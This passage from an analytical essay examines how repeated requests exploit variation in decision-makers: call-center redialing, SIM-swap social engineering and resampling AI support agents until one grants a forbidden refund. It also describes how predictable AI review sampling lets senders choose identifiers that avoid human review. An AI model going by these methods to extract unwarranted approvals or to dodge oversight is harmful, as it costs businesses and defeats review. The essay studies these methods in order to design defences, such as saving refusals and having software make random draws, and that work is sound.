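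Shared prescription records leave more room for legitimate second requests than the asylum system does. A doctor who finds an earlier prescription can ask about it and still prescribe, for instance because the patient has had surgery or the first drug didn't work. An asylum official can fully examine a repeated claim only if it contains new elements, as the law requires. Someone whom the first country wrongly refused on complete evidence therefore needs an appeal rather than a new claim, as with second habeas applications in England.

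Favorable decisions can be useful information too. If countries share only refusals, linked records will help officials reject claims but not correct mistakes. In a pending case, a Dutch court has asked the Court of Justice how far officials must consider another member state's decision in an applicant's favor and the evidence behind it, according to the EUAA's *Quarterly Overview of Asylum Case Law* (2026).

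### What linked records need

Record linkage needs a stable identity so that the second decision-maker can tell that the same person has asked before. Fingerprints are much harder to change than a name or address. A patient can evade an opioid database by using someone else's identity card, but an asylum seeker who gives a false name can still be identified by fingerprints. However, Eurodac rejected 27,481 sets of prints in 2025, about 3%, because the quality was too poor, and countries had to submit them again.

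With either method, someone still needs to check a match. Under the Eurodac rules that applied in 2025, a fingerprint expert had to verify it. A doctor who sees an unexpected prescription can ask the patient or call the pharmacy. Refusing without checking may punish the patient for someone else's record. A false match can do more harm to an asylum seeker, who may face a transfer to another country, so the stronger check makes sense.

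The records also have to cover the places where people can ask. When each American state kept a separate database, patients could avoid their own state's records by crossing a border, and the Medicare study suggests that some did. Eurodac covers most of Europe, but not Britain, which lost access after leaving the EU. Gaps matter out of proportion to their size because people who expect a refusal have a reason to look for them.

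Finally, a shared record helps only if it is checked. Eurodac automatically compares every new asylum applicant's fingerprints, while an opioid database depends on a busy doctor searching it. Suppose a database matches patients correctly 95% of the time and contains 90% of their earlier prescriptions, and doctors check it for 10% of new prescriptions, as in Rhode Island. If these chances are independent, a doctor will see a given earlier prescription only 8.6% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1). Requiring doctors to check every time would raise this to 85.5%, while perfect matching without more checks would raise it only to 9%.

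## Customers who hang up and call again

An airline or a bank can recognize a returning customer more easily than a doctor can, because the caller usually has to give a booking or account number. Customers can still call back and get a different answer from a second employee, especially if the first didn't record the refusal. Frequent flyers call this "hang up, call again". It is redrawing, since callers can't normally pick who answers.

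### Advice from frequent flyers

The travel blogger Gary Leff describes a typical case in *American Agent Fixed a 204,000-Mile Award Mistake In 3 minutes*, on View from the Wing. A reader had put four business-class award seats from Phoenix to Auckland on hold at 84,000 miles each. American Airlines canceled the hold a day earlier than its website had promised, and the price rose to 135,000 miles each. The airline's Twitter staff said they couldn't help. The reader hung up, called back and reached an employee who gave them an email address to send the original hold to. American then issued the tickets at the old price.

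Leff advises callers to be pleasant and never to argue. An employee who has to defend a refusal may record it in the booking, and later employees rarely contradict a note. A commenter on the blog suggests telling the employee that you'll have to live with the answer, then waiting a while before calling again.

Leff gives several reasons why employees differ. Some know the rules better or try harder, and some are more willing to bend them. The booking systems are complicated, so an employee may search badly and conclude that something is impossible. A company that judges employees by how many calls they finish also gives them little reason to spend half an hour on a hard problem.

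These accounts are anecdotes. People write about the call that saved them 204,000 miles but seldom about three calls that failed, so we can't tell from the accounts how often calling again works.

### What tests and call records show

When the British consumer group Which? contacted eight large airlines with simple requests in April 2024, two KLM employees treated the same request differently. The first wouldn't correct a misspelled name until the researcher emailed a picture of a passport. The researcher phoned back, and the second fixed the name immediately. The test was small, and Wizz Air, one of the airlines it criticized, complained that Which? had presented a handful of experiences as representative.

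Companies can count repeat calls, but most repeat callers probably aren't shopping for a better answer. At an American energy company studied by the consulting firm McKinsey, about 20% of calls were repeats. Customers called back because a transfer had gone wrong, a bill was confusing or they wanted to know whether a payment had arrived. The company cut repeat calls by 25 to 50% by fixing problems like these, so at least a quarter of the repeat calls had causes other than shopping for a better answer.

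The same records suggest that coaching reduces repeat calls. Part-time employees tended to have more repeat calls than full-time ones, and they also got less coaching. The more time a supervisor spent with an employee, the fewer of that employee's customers called back. Length of service was not related to repeat calls. These are correlations, and customers may call again because an approval confused them as well as because they were refused.

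### Moving a phone number to a new SIM

Inconsistent staff can also help criminals. A SIM card links a phone number to a device. A thief who persuades a carrier to move someone's number to a new card receives that person's calls and texts, including the login codes that many websites send.

For *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues tested the identity checks at five American carriers, opening ten prepaid accounts with each. Research assistants then called customer service once for each account, playing an attacker who knew little beyond the customer's name and number, and asked to move the number to a new SIM card. The carriers did so in 39 of the 50 calls.

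| Carrier | Calls | Changes made |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 10 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 |
| Verizon | 10 | 10 |
| Tracfone | 10 | 6 |
| US Mobile | 10 | 3 |

Staff at the three largest carriers consistently gave the wrong answer. *Noise* would call this bias, and an attacker would not have needed to call again. At Tracfone and US Mobile, the result varied from call to call because some employees didn't follow the carrier's procedure. If each call to a carrier had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of three calls would succeed 66% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the study didn't test repeat calls and ten calls are too few to measure a carrier's success rate precisely. Tracfone's true rate, for example, could plausibly have been anywhere from 26% to 88%.

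Lee and colleagues recommended that carriers stop callers from trying repeatedly. After a failed check, a carrier could refuse further requests for a time, or wait 24 hours and alert the customer by text or email. The alert reaches the one person with a strong reason to object, who is otherwise absent from the call. They also wanted better training, but warned that carriers needed technical safeguards too.

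T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had dropped one of the methods they criticized. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, began work on new rules in 2021 and adopted them in November 2023. Lee and colleagues count more than 50 citations of their study in the rules.

The FCC (2023) rules require carriers to use secure identity checks before moving a number and to tell the customer immediately about any request. Carriers must also keep records of requests, have a process for responding to failed checks, and hide customer data from employees until the caller passes, according to a summary of the order from the FCC. Customers can also lock their accounts against such changes, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The rules let each carrier choose which identity check to use (HWG, 2023).

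The rules were slow to take effect. In July 2024 the FCC suspended the deadline for all of them until the Office of Management and Budget had reviewed the paperwork they require, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). The office approved them in January 2025, but the FCC still had to publish a notice before they applied.

T-Mobile says that successful SIM swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* (2026). The company credits identity checks and account locks, among other steps. The FCC adopted its rules after 2022, so they can't explain the whole decline.

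### Notes on the account

The simplest defense against redialing is for employees to record what the customer asked for and why the company refused, so that whoever takes the next call can read it. In *a simple tip*, a frequent flyer posting as CPRich (2015) warned that some airlines note every call, so an employee may tell a redialer that they can see a call on the same topic from five minutes earlier.

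In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How do you fix your most common travel problems?*, the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott explains that big companies now use caller ID to link calls to a customer's reservation and loyalty number, and that travel insurers document every call. At smaller companies, he thinks, a customer can still start over unless the employee recorded the conversation. An automatic log is harder to avoid than a handwritten note, but if it contains only the time of the call, the next employee can't tell from it that a colleague already refused the request.

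Notes can also preserve mistakes. If later employees rarely contradict an earlier answer, a customer whom the first employee misunderstood may get the same wrong answer on every later call. The reviewers who marked papers down after learning of an earlier rejection could have repeated a mistake in the same way. A note that gives the reason for a refusal at least lets the next employee check that reason.

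Customers can usually return an item only to the chain that sold it, so few can take one refund request from store to store. But someone who abuses return policies can spread returns across many stores, much as some patients collected prescriptions from several doctors. Some retailers use an outside service that tracks each customer's returns and advises the store whether to accept the next one. If the service pools records from several chains, it can detect a pattern that no single chain would see.

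Pooling records can also spread one store's error about a customer to the others. An honest person who orders three sizes and returns two may look much like an abuser. Abusers can also get around the record by using a relative's identity or shopping at a chain that hasn't joined.

### Sending the caller back to the same person

A call center can also route a repeat caller to the employee who took the last call. *Reaching the Same Telephone Agent Two Times in a Row* (Klint, 2013) reported that this had happened to Klint at least a dozen times in a year, with several airlines. A US Airways employee told him there was "a system in place" for it. Commenters who said they worked with such systems agreed, and one noted that this routing makes it harder to get around a policy by hanging up on a strict employee and calling again.

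Some of these customers may have reached the same employee by chance. Another commenter pointed out that an employee who has just finished a call is one of the few who are free. If 90 of 100 employees are busy, a customer who redials at once has about a one in ten chance of reaching the same person, even without special routing.

As in the earlier example of lenient and strict deciders, a customer who asks again has a worse chance with the person who just refused them than with someone else. The difference should be larger on the phone, because the employee will remember a call from two minutes ago. But routing the customer back to the same employee works only while that employee is available. If the customer calls back the next morning, the employee may be off duty, and making customers wait for one person lengthens the queue. This routing also doesn't help a customer whom the first employee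 wrongly refused.

### Limiting what employees can decide

Companies can instead give employees less room to differ. Many let staff approve small refunds alone but require a supervisor's approval above a set amount. A customer who calls again then reaches a new employee but perhaps the same supervisor, and a few supervisors are easier to keep consistent than hundreds of employees. Customers can still try several employees for refunds below the limit, and may learn to ask for slightly less than the limit. Some also treat the supervisor as a second chance, and one commenter on Leff's blog considers asking for a supervisor a better tactic than calling again.

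Requiring approval can cause repeat calls. At another company that McKinsey describes, the repeat-call rate was generally 4 to 8% higher between 7 and 10 in the morning than the rest of the day. Fewer team leaders worked early shifts, so employees had trouble passing problems up to them, and customers had to call back later. The company fixed this by changing the team leaders' schedules.

A stricter method is to write the eligibility rule into the software so that no employee can override it. If the system allows refunds for 30 days, every employee has to refuse a customer who calls on day 31, so p in the stopping condition pV > c is zero. This fully removes the reward for calling again only if the software also determines the facts. If employees choose the reason for the refund from a menu, a customer can still call until one picks a reason that qualifies.

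Fixed rules handle unusual cases badly. Ryanair's automated phone system disconnected a Which? researcher because the flight was more than 30 days away, and the researcher got through only by calling the day before departure. In Leff's story, the airline's own system apparently ended the hold too early, and the customer would have been left with the higher price if no one at the company could override the software.

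### When another call corrects a mistake

Leff suggests a "rule of three", which means not believing a no until you have heard it three times. Suppose employees grant 80% of valid requests and 10% of invalid ones, and half of all callers have a valid request. After one refusal, the request still has an 18% chance of being valid. After three refusals from different employees, the chance is about 1%.

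The rule also helps customers with invalid requests, just as repeated attempts helped weak claims in the earlier table. Calling three times raises their chance of success from 10% to 27%. Leff says his advice also helps customers find someone sympathetic enough to bend the rules.

If all three employees read the same faulty instructions, or the same note from the first call, three refusals are hardly better evidence than one. The customer then needs to complain or appeal to reach someone with the authority to question the instructions.

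Redialing is easiest to defend when there is a right answer and the customer can prove it. American Airlines had promised to hold the seats until a certain date, and the reader had proof of that promise. A second employee who reverses the refusal after seeing the proof is correcting an error. If the customer is instead asking the airline to waive a fee as a favor, both employees may have acted within their discretion, and the one who says yes is mostly rewarding persistence. A company that doesn't want to reward persistence could let employees reopen a refusal only when the customer brings a document or points to a rule, much as English courts require fresh evidence for a second habeas application.

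### AI agents that make the call

Time on hold has always limited how often customers call again, but software can now do much of the waiting. Grok Bot, an AI agent from SpaceXSI, can call businesses, work through phone menus, wait on hold and negotiate bills, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026). It comes with subscriptions that cost $30 to $200 a month (Hembree, *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*, 2026).

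Hembree also describes a video by Peter Yang, a technology creator, in which Grok Bot negotiated his Comcast internet bill. The call took about 25 minutes. The bot turned down three attempts to sell more services, cited a competitor's offer and asked Yang to approve the final terms. Yang says the new deal saves him nearly $500 a year.

CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (2026) includes an interview with Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco who uses an AI agent called Fo. She says Fo booked an appointment with her electric company, which saved her several calls and about 40 minutes. It also handles returns she used to skip because they were too annoying, and has recovered $250 for her.

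None of these people describes an AI agent that redialed after a refusal. But Roszak now requests returns that weren't worth her time before, and customers should likewise be more willing to ask again when asking takes less time. Suppose a customer wants a $100 refund, a call takes 40 minutes, and the customer values that time at $30 an hour. Each call costs $20, so calling makes sense only if the chance of success is above 20%. If an AI agent makes the call and the customer spends two minutes approving it and reading the result, the cost falls to $1 and the threshold to 1%.

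If each call has a 10% chance of success, that customer wouldn't have called at all without the AI agent. With it, the customer can profit by calling until someone agrees, which takes ten calls on average. If each call costs the company $10 in staff time, it spends $100 on those calls and then pays the $100 refund. The company might do better to pay on the first call, though that would encourage more people to ask. The patent office had a similar reason to grant doubtful applications when it expected applicants to return.

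Long calls through Grok Bot use up part of a weekly allowance, and SpaceXSI's terms forbid mass calling. The version available in early December 2026 has no per-call fee, but the user must approve each call before it starts, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (2026). Approving a tenth call is still much less work than making it yourself.

These details also affect how well companies can recognize repeat callers. Grok Bot at first used temporary phone numbers, which would have defeated a system that matched calls by caller ID. It can now call from the user's verified number. It must also say that it is a virtual assistant, so an employee knows that the caller may have spent little time on the request. If the request concerns a particular booking or bill, the caller has to identify it, so account notes work as well against an AI caller as against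 a person.

Routing repeat callers to the same employee probably works less well against AI agents. A person may be embarrassed to reach the same employee again, or unwilling to wait until the next day for a different one, but neither is much of a burden for a customer when software makes the call.

### California's right to reach a person

Companies are also automating customer support. SpaceXSI (2026) says it uses Grok Bot for its own and has resolved requests for as little as 20 to 30 cents each. At that price, ten repeat requests cost a company at most $3, so it has less reason to discourage them. At first, the bot could write internal notes on its own but needed a person's approval for any other change.

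A California law will let customers bypass such systems from January 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must let customers ask for a human representative during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. They must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes at a time and one hour in total. Hospitals, credit reporting agencies and some utility services are exempt. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

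This in effect gives a customer whom a chatbot has refused the right to a second decision-maker, but not necessarily one who can reverse the refusal. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, had asked legislators to clarify whether any live employee would do or only one able to resolve the problem. The final text requires a person who provides customer service or support, but not one with authority to overrule the chatbot. If the software determines who is eligible, the customer may wait 15 minutes and get the same refusal.

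The law also doesn't limit how often a customer may ask for a person. It defines a customer as a natural person living in California and doesn't mention AI agents that call on a customer's behalf, so it is unclear whether a company must connect such an agent to an employee. Companies are preparing for more handoffs from AI to employees, and Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building them into their AI service products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

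A customer may not need a person to get a second opinion, though, if the company's chatbot gives a different answer when asked again.

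## How much an AI agent's decision changes when it is asked again

A support chatbot can refuse a refund and grant it a minute later, even if the customer's words and the company's policy stay the same. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces such changes to several sources. Its main example is a support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and pass cases to an employee.

### Where the randomness comes from

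An agent's language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Each new token affects the ones after it, so a small early difference can grow. In one run the support agent might check the customer's account first, while in another it might ask a question or recommend passing the case to an employee.

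A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters in the draw. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score. Higher temperatures make lower-scoring tokens more likely to be picked.

Even at a temperature of 0, an agent can answer the same prompt differently. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

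Information from outside the model can change too. An agent may look up an order in a live database, check the date, or wait for another program that doesn't reply in time. A customer who asks on the last day of a return period and again the next morning can get two different answers even if nothing in the model is random.

### Why a fresh session has no memory of the last one

Using a model doesn't change its parameters, the numbers set during training. For each reply, it works only from the text the company's software gives it, which may include the conversation so far and notes from the customer's account. A new session starts without the old conversation, so unless the software adds a record of an earlier refusal, the model can't distinguish the second request from the first.

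In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a court case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The documents were too long to send together, and the model wouldn't have retained them if they were sent one at a time. Posner and Saran therefore had it summarize the longest ones first, then sent the summaries and the other documents in a single request.

### Many copies of one decider

Some employees in a call center are more lenient than others, but 100 copies of one model all have the same parameters, so no copy is reliably more lenient than the rest. A caller who keeps opening fresh sessions is instead using the variation in the model's own answers (within-decider variation). A resampled AI agent is one that receives the same request repeatedly in fresh sessions and produces a new random output each time.

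In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) accept a critic's point that repeated runs of a model are more like several responses from one person than responses from a varied population. A resampled agent is therefore like the single decider with varying answers in the earlier example. Each refusal makes it more likely that the model is strict about this kind of request, so asking it three times helps a requester less than asking three different people.

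Variation between deciders returns when the caller can choose among models, or when a company replaces one version with another. A customer usually can't pick the model behind a company's chatbot, but may notice that the chatbot became more generous after an update.

### What five tries are worth

Suppose an agent approves a particular refund 30% of the time. The chance that five separate tries all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the customer has about an 83% chance of at least one approval. A customer who keeps asking until the agent approves needs about 3.3 tries on average.

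Lowering the temperature can change the odds of approval a lot. If the decision depended on a single token with two possible values, halving the temperature would square the odds, reducing the chance of approval from 30% to about 16%.

| Temperature | Chance of approval per try | Chance of at least one approval in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 7% |
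| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Real agents usually write many tokens before they reach a decision, so the effect is less exact than this, and the numerical differences between servers remain. A lower temperature also favors whichever answer is more likely, whether or not it is right. If a model wrongly approved a request 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would do so almost every time at 0.2. Companies can't always choose the temperature. Posner and Saran had to run GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at a temperature of 1 because OpenAI doesn't let users change that setting.

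### Hard legal questions asked 20 times

In an early study of repeated answers, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals cases in which a judge had dissented. They had a model summarize the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed. Then they asked three models from 2024 which side should win, sending each question 20 times in identical words at a temperature of 0.

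A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. By this measure, Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Someone who asked each question only twice would see disagreement less often. If 19 answers favor one side and one favors the other, two answers picked at random disagree only 10% of the time. But a person who needs just one favorable answer can keep asking until it comes up.

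Twenty calls can also miss rare answers. A model that favors the other side 1% of the time has an 82% chance of never doing so in 20 calls, which would make its decision look stable. Someone who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting the rare answer at least once.

The cases were chosen to be close, and the judges themselves had disagreed on them. A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. For example, all three models gave contradictory answers on a commercial speech case that depended on whether a restriction was broader than necessary.

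The three models' answers were mostly unstable on different questions. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A caller therefore couldn't reliably tell from one model's behavior which requests were worth repeating with another.

### Repeat runs of newer models

Newer models still change their answers when asked again. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three of the faster, cheaper models as graders of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. In September 2026 they sent identical requests a second time for a random tenth of the material, about 530 verdicts per model. GPT-5.6 Luna changed 13.8% of its verdicts, Gemini 3.8 Flash 7.4% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 12.1%.

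The graders changed 4 to 5% of their verdicts when asked again whether a chemistry answer contained a particular point, compared with 12 to 18% when they rated essays on a scale. A scale offers more ways to disagree, but essay quality is also more a matter of judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch also reran Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of writing an answer, on yes-or-no questions. Its verdicts changed only where the probability was near the cutoff.

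Refund requests are closer to the calls in the previous section. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around unclear parts of Amazon's return policy, such as what counts as "unused". A second AI model played the customer, and the agent's options included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a denial and a transfer to an employee. To measure repeatability, they ran each of four models three times on 98 combinations of request and customer.

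| Model | How often two runs reached the same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6% |

The last figure is low even for a decision with several possible outcomes. Two outcomes drawn at random from all the four models' decisions in the main test would match about 20% of the time.

The table probably overstates how much the agents themselves varied, because the simulated customer's messages also changed from run to run. The test also used only requests that the policy left open. When two people marked which outcomes were plausible for ten of these requests, they disagreed substantially too. A different outcome does not always help the customer, who might get a partial refund instead of a replacement.

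Overall scores on customer-service tests can hide how much a model's decisions vary when it is asked again. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on how well they completed support cases with set policies, and the scores ranged from 22.66 for MiniMax M3 to 94.15 for Gemini 3.8. A score of 80 could mean that a model handles 80% of cases correctly every time, in which case asking again changes nothing. It could also mean that the model handles every case correctly 80% of the time. A customer who wants a refund that the policy forbids might then have a 67% chance of getting it within five tries, if every mistake went in the customer's favor.

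All these tests used prepared texts or simulated customers, so they can't show how often real customers ask a deployed agent again after a refusal, or how often asking again works. A deployed agent may see notes on the account or have firm limits on refunds, and either would make a second try less likely to succeed than these tests suggest.

### Cases where the answer stays the same

Some models now answer clearer questions the same way every time. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran repeated an experiment in which 61 US federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. A court had awarded the injured passenger $750,000. Kansas law would reduce the award to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. Some judges had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, and others the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which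 the experiment's designers took to mean the state where both parties lived.

The judges gave the legally expected answer 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave it in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions of the case. A litigant who wanted the other answer would have had a good chance with a new judge, but apparently almost none with another run of either model. Very rare exceptions are still possible, since a model that departed from the expected answer 1% of the time would have a 13% chance of giving it in all 200 runs.

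Other models gave the expected answer between 50% and 92% of the time, but these rates don't show how much a second try would help. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, whichever rule it had to follow. It was right every time under one rule and wrong every time under the other. Asking it again would not have changed its answer, but a litigant who knew which law it applied could have chosen GPT-4.1 whenever that law favored their side.

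GPT-5 reached the same outcome only 34% of the time in the retail test. That test had more possible outcomes, and its conversations varied, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that is very consistent when applying a clear rule can be quite erratic when the policy allows several answers.

However, a model may give the same answer every time to a question on which people disagree. Posner and Saran doubt that the "most significant relationship" test allows only one answer. If it allows more, some of the judges who departed from the expected answer were using legitimate discretion. GPT-5 still reached the same result in every run, so a company or court can't treat a model's consistency as proof that a case was clear.

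The older GPT-4o was consistent in one version of a case and inconsistent in another. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran had it decide a war crimes appeal that 31 judges had considered in an earlier experiment. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of 50 runs. When the precedent supported reversal, it reversed the conviction in only about a quarter of the runs. At that rate, a defendant who could ask five times and keep the best result would have about a 75% chance of a reversal.

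### Rewording a request

Rewording a request is different from repeating it, because the new wording may change the model's answer even if the model would answer each version the same way every time.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated the effect of repeating a request from the effect of rewording it. They had models decide which of two texts was better, using 48 wordings of the instructions and repeating each exact request four times. At a temperature of 1, two identical requests to Qwen3.6-27B got different verdicts about 35% of the time. At a temperature of 0, this fell to 0.6%, but their measure of how much the verdict depended on the wording rose almost fivefold. Lowering the temperature would therefore remove most of what a caller could gain by repeating an identical request to this model, but the caller could still gain by rewording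 it.

The graders that Rao and Callison-Burch tested also responded to a change in format. When Luna judged all of a text's criteria together instead of one at a time, 22.9% of its verdicts changed, compared with 13.8% when it received the identical request twice. The two formats were tested eight days apart, so something other than the format may explain part of the difference.

A customer's behavior can also affect the outcome. In the retail test, extraverted and anxious customers got slightly better outcomes, and agreeable ones got slightly worse outcomes. Like the frequent flyers' advice about how to talk to an airline employee, these results concern how the customer behaves. They don't show what would happen if the same customer sent the same message twice.

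### Trying a different model

Models can disagree with each other as much as people do. All four models in the retail test agreed on only 4.2% of the 400 scenarios. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company but reached the same outcome just 21.1% of the time, less often than either model repeated its own outcome when asked again. A customer who could choose between them would be more likely to get a different answer by switching models than by asking the same one again.

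In the car accident experiment, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout tended to avoid the limit on damages, as the human judges did. An injured plaintiff who knew this would prefer them to GPT-5. The plaintiff would be choosing a decision-maker by its known tendencies, as claimants do when they look up a disability judge's record.

Switching models is less useful when they make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the three other graders repeated 96% of the errors Jev had made with high confidence. If their errors had been independent, they would have repeated about half. A person wrongly refused by one model may therefore get the same wrong answer from several others, although a human reviewer might notice the mistake.

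### How a resampled agent differs from a pool of people

The largest practical difference is the cost of a try. Luna produced 5,003 grading verdicts for $1.84, so 100 tries at that price would cost less than 4 cents. A longer support conversation would cost more, but the company normally pays for its chatbot. The customer mainly spends time typing, or almost no time if another program does it.

When each try costs little, even an unlikely approval is worth pursuing. Another try is worthwhile if pV > c, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the refund and c is the customer's cost per try. For a $100 refund, the chance of success must be above 0.01% if each try costs one cent, compared with 20% when each try was a $20 phone call.

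An agent can also handle many tries at once. Luna finished its 5,003 verdicts in about 14 minutes, with up to 16 requests running at once. A customer on the phone normally speaks to one employee at a time, and a judge in the car accident experiment had 50 minutes for a single decision. Someone who opens 20 chat sessions at the same time may get an approval before the company has recorded the first refusal.

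It is also much easier to repeat a request exactly to an AI agent than to a person. An employee may remember the first request, and a caller may tell the story differently the second time. Text pasted into a fresh session is identical, and the first refusal doesn't affect the second answer. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one approval in n independent tries that each have chance p, therefore fits an agent better than a person, provided that the model, the account records and the other information the agent uses stay the same.

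People's answers also change when they are tired or in a hurry, which gives a caller some reason to pick a good time. An AI agent doesn't get tired, and the software draws its five-thousandth answer in the same way as its first, so the caller can send the request again without waiting for a better time.

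## Which limits on repeated requests work for AI agents

Suppose a customer asks a store's AI support agent for an $80 refund that the store's policy forbids, and the agent wrongly approves such requests 5% of the time. Each try is worth $4 to the customer on average. If trying means a phone call that takes $10 worth of the customer's time, asking isn't worthwhile even once. If it means a chat message that costs 10 cents, the customer can keep asking until the agent approves, which on average takes 20 tries and costs $2.

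The store's risk depends on how many separate decisions the customer can get. As with the weak claims in the earlier example, the chance of a wrong approval is 5% with one decision but 40% with ten. With a hundred, it would be 99.4%.

This assumes that every forbidden request is equally likely to succeed. If one forbidden request in ten instead succeeds half the time and the others never do, the average success rate is still 5%, but ten tries per request raise it only to 10%. A store can find out which pattern its agent follows by running the same requests through it many times.

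Few companies publish how their AI agents treat repeated requests, so the case for most of the limits below rests on analogy with human institutions.

### Random assignment

Courts assign judges at random so that litigants can't choose among judges who differ. Sending a customer to a random copy of an AI model adds no such protection, because the copies are all the same and each new session already generates a new answer at random.

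Assigning the model or version at random helps if customers could otherwise choose it. Say an old version of the agent wrongly approves 20% of forbidden refunds, a new version approves 5%, and both are still available. A customer who knows this will pick the old one. Drawing the version at random cuts the customer's chance of getting a forbidden refund from 20% to 12.5%. But if the store draws again for every session, ten sessions still give the customer a 74% chance, so the first draw has to hold for the whole case. The store could also retire the old version.

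A store may also want an employee to check a random sample of requests, and it could let the AI agent choose them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested four models on this task in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. Each model saw one customer request at a time and had to send about 1% of them to human review, at random and regardless of content.

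The requests carried identifiers, which are long random numbers that computers use to label records. In one test of 1,008 requests, the policy called for selecting about ten, and GPT-6 Sol selected 17. All 17 were among the 18 requests whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of possible values. In an earlier test of the same size, GPT-6 Luna selected four requests, Claude Sonnet 5 selected two and Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none.

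Anyone who knew Sol's rule and could choose identifiers could therefore avoid review, although Ezaki and colleagues didn't test whether a real sender would succeed. Forbidding the models to use the identifier or any other part of the request didn't help, because all four then selected nothing in 96 answers each.

The models did much better when the request included a random number from outside. They followed it in 383 of 384 answers, without any instruction on how to use it. In that test, half of the numbers meant that the request should be reviewed, so the task was easier than picking out one request in a hundred. In a larger test at the 1% rate, all four models selected the six requests that should have been reviewed, and two also selected a few others.

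Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found the same weakness in a simpler task. Six models had to pick one of two letters with a stated probability, such as 10% or 75%. None did this reliably without help, and showing them their own earlier choices didn't fix this. Giving them a random number generator improved the results sharply.

Ordinary software should therefore make the draw. Ezaki and colleagues recommend this, and say senders shouldn't be able to influence or foresee the result. They also mention a version that would suit repeated requests, though they didn't test it. The software combines a stable identifier, such as an order number, with a secret key and converts the result into a number. The same order always gets the same draw, so a customer who comes back can't get a new one.

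### Keeping the record with the case

Record linkage should work well for AI agents if the record is tied to the case rather than the chat session. The store's software can look up the order number before it passes a new request to the model. If it finds a refusal, it can repeat that answer without calling the model. Opioid databases depended on busy doctors to search them, but software can run this check on every request.

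The software should save the decision rather than rely on the model to reproduce it. A company can sometimes make a model's random draws repeatable by fixing a starting number called a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't stop a database record or webpage from changing between runs.

In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, began a trial of a system of this kind in six states. In the trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private companies use AI, together with clinicians, to review whether Medicare should pay for certain procedures. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have the bill reviewed afterward.

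The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the procedure for these companies in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). Each advance request gets a tracking number, which the company matches to the request using details such as the patient's name and date of birth and the doctor's national identifier. The company may dismiss a second request from the same doctor for the same patient and treatment if it arrives before a decision on the first.

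A rule on duplicate requests matters more for AI agents than for people, because a customer can open many chat sessions at once. A store's software can mark an order as under review when the first request arrives and hold the others until the agent decides.

CMS's definition of a duplicate doesn't cover a second doctor's request for the same treatment for the same patient. For refunds, an order number is a better way to identify repeated requests because it stays the same whoever asks.

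A saved refusal can also influence a model that sees it. Novice reviewers gave papers lower scores when they knew about an earlier rejection, and an AI agent might similarly refuse more often when it sees an earlier refusal. A store could measure this by running the same requests with and without the saved refusal.

### New accounts, shared identities and reworded requests

Some requests, such as those for a goodwill credit or a second free trial, have no order number, so the store has to recognize the person asking. If it recognizes only the account, a customer can open ten accounts and get ten separate decisions, which raises the chance of a wrong approval to 40%.

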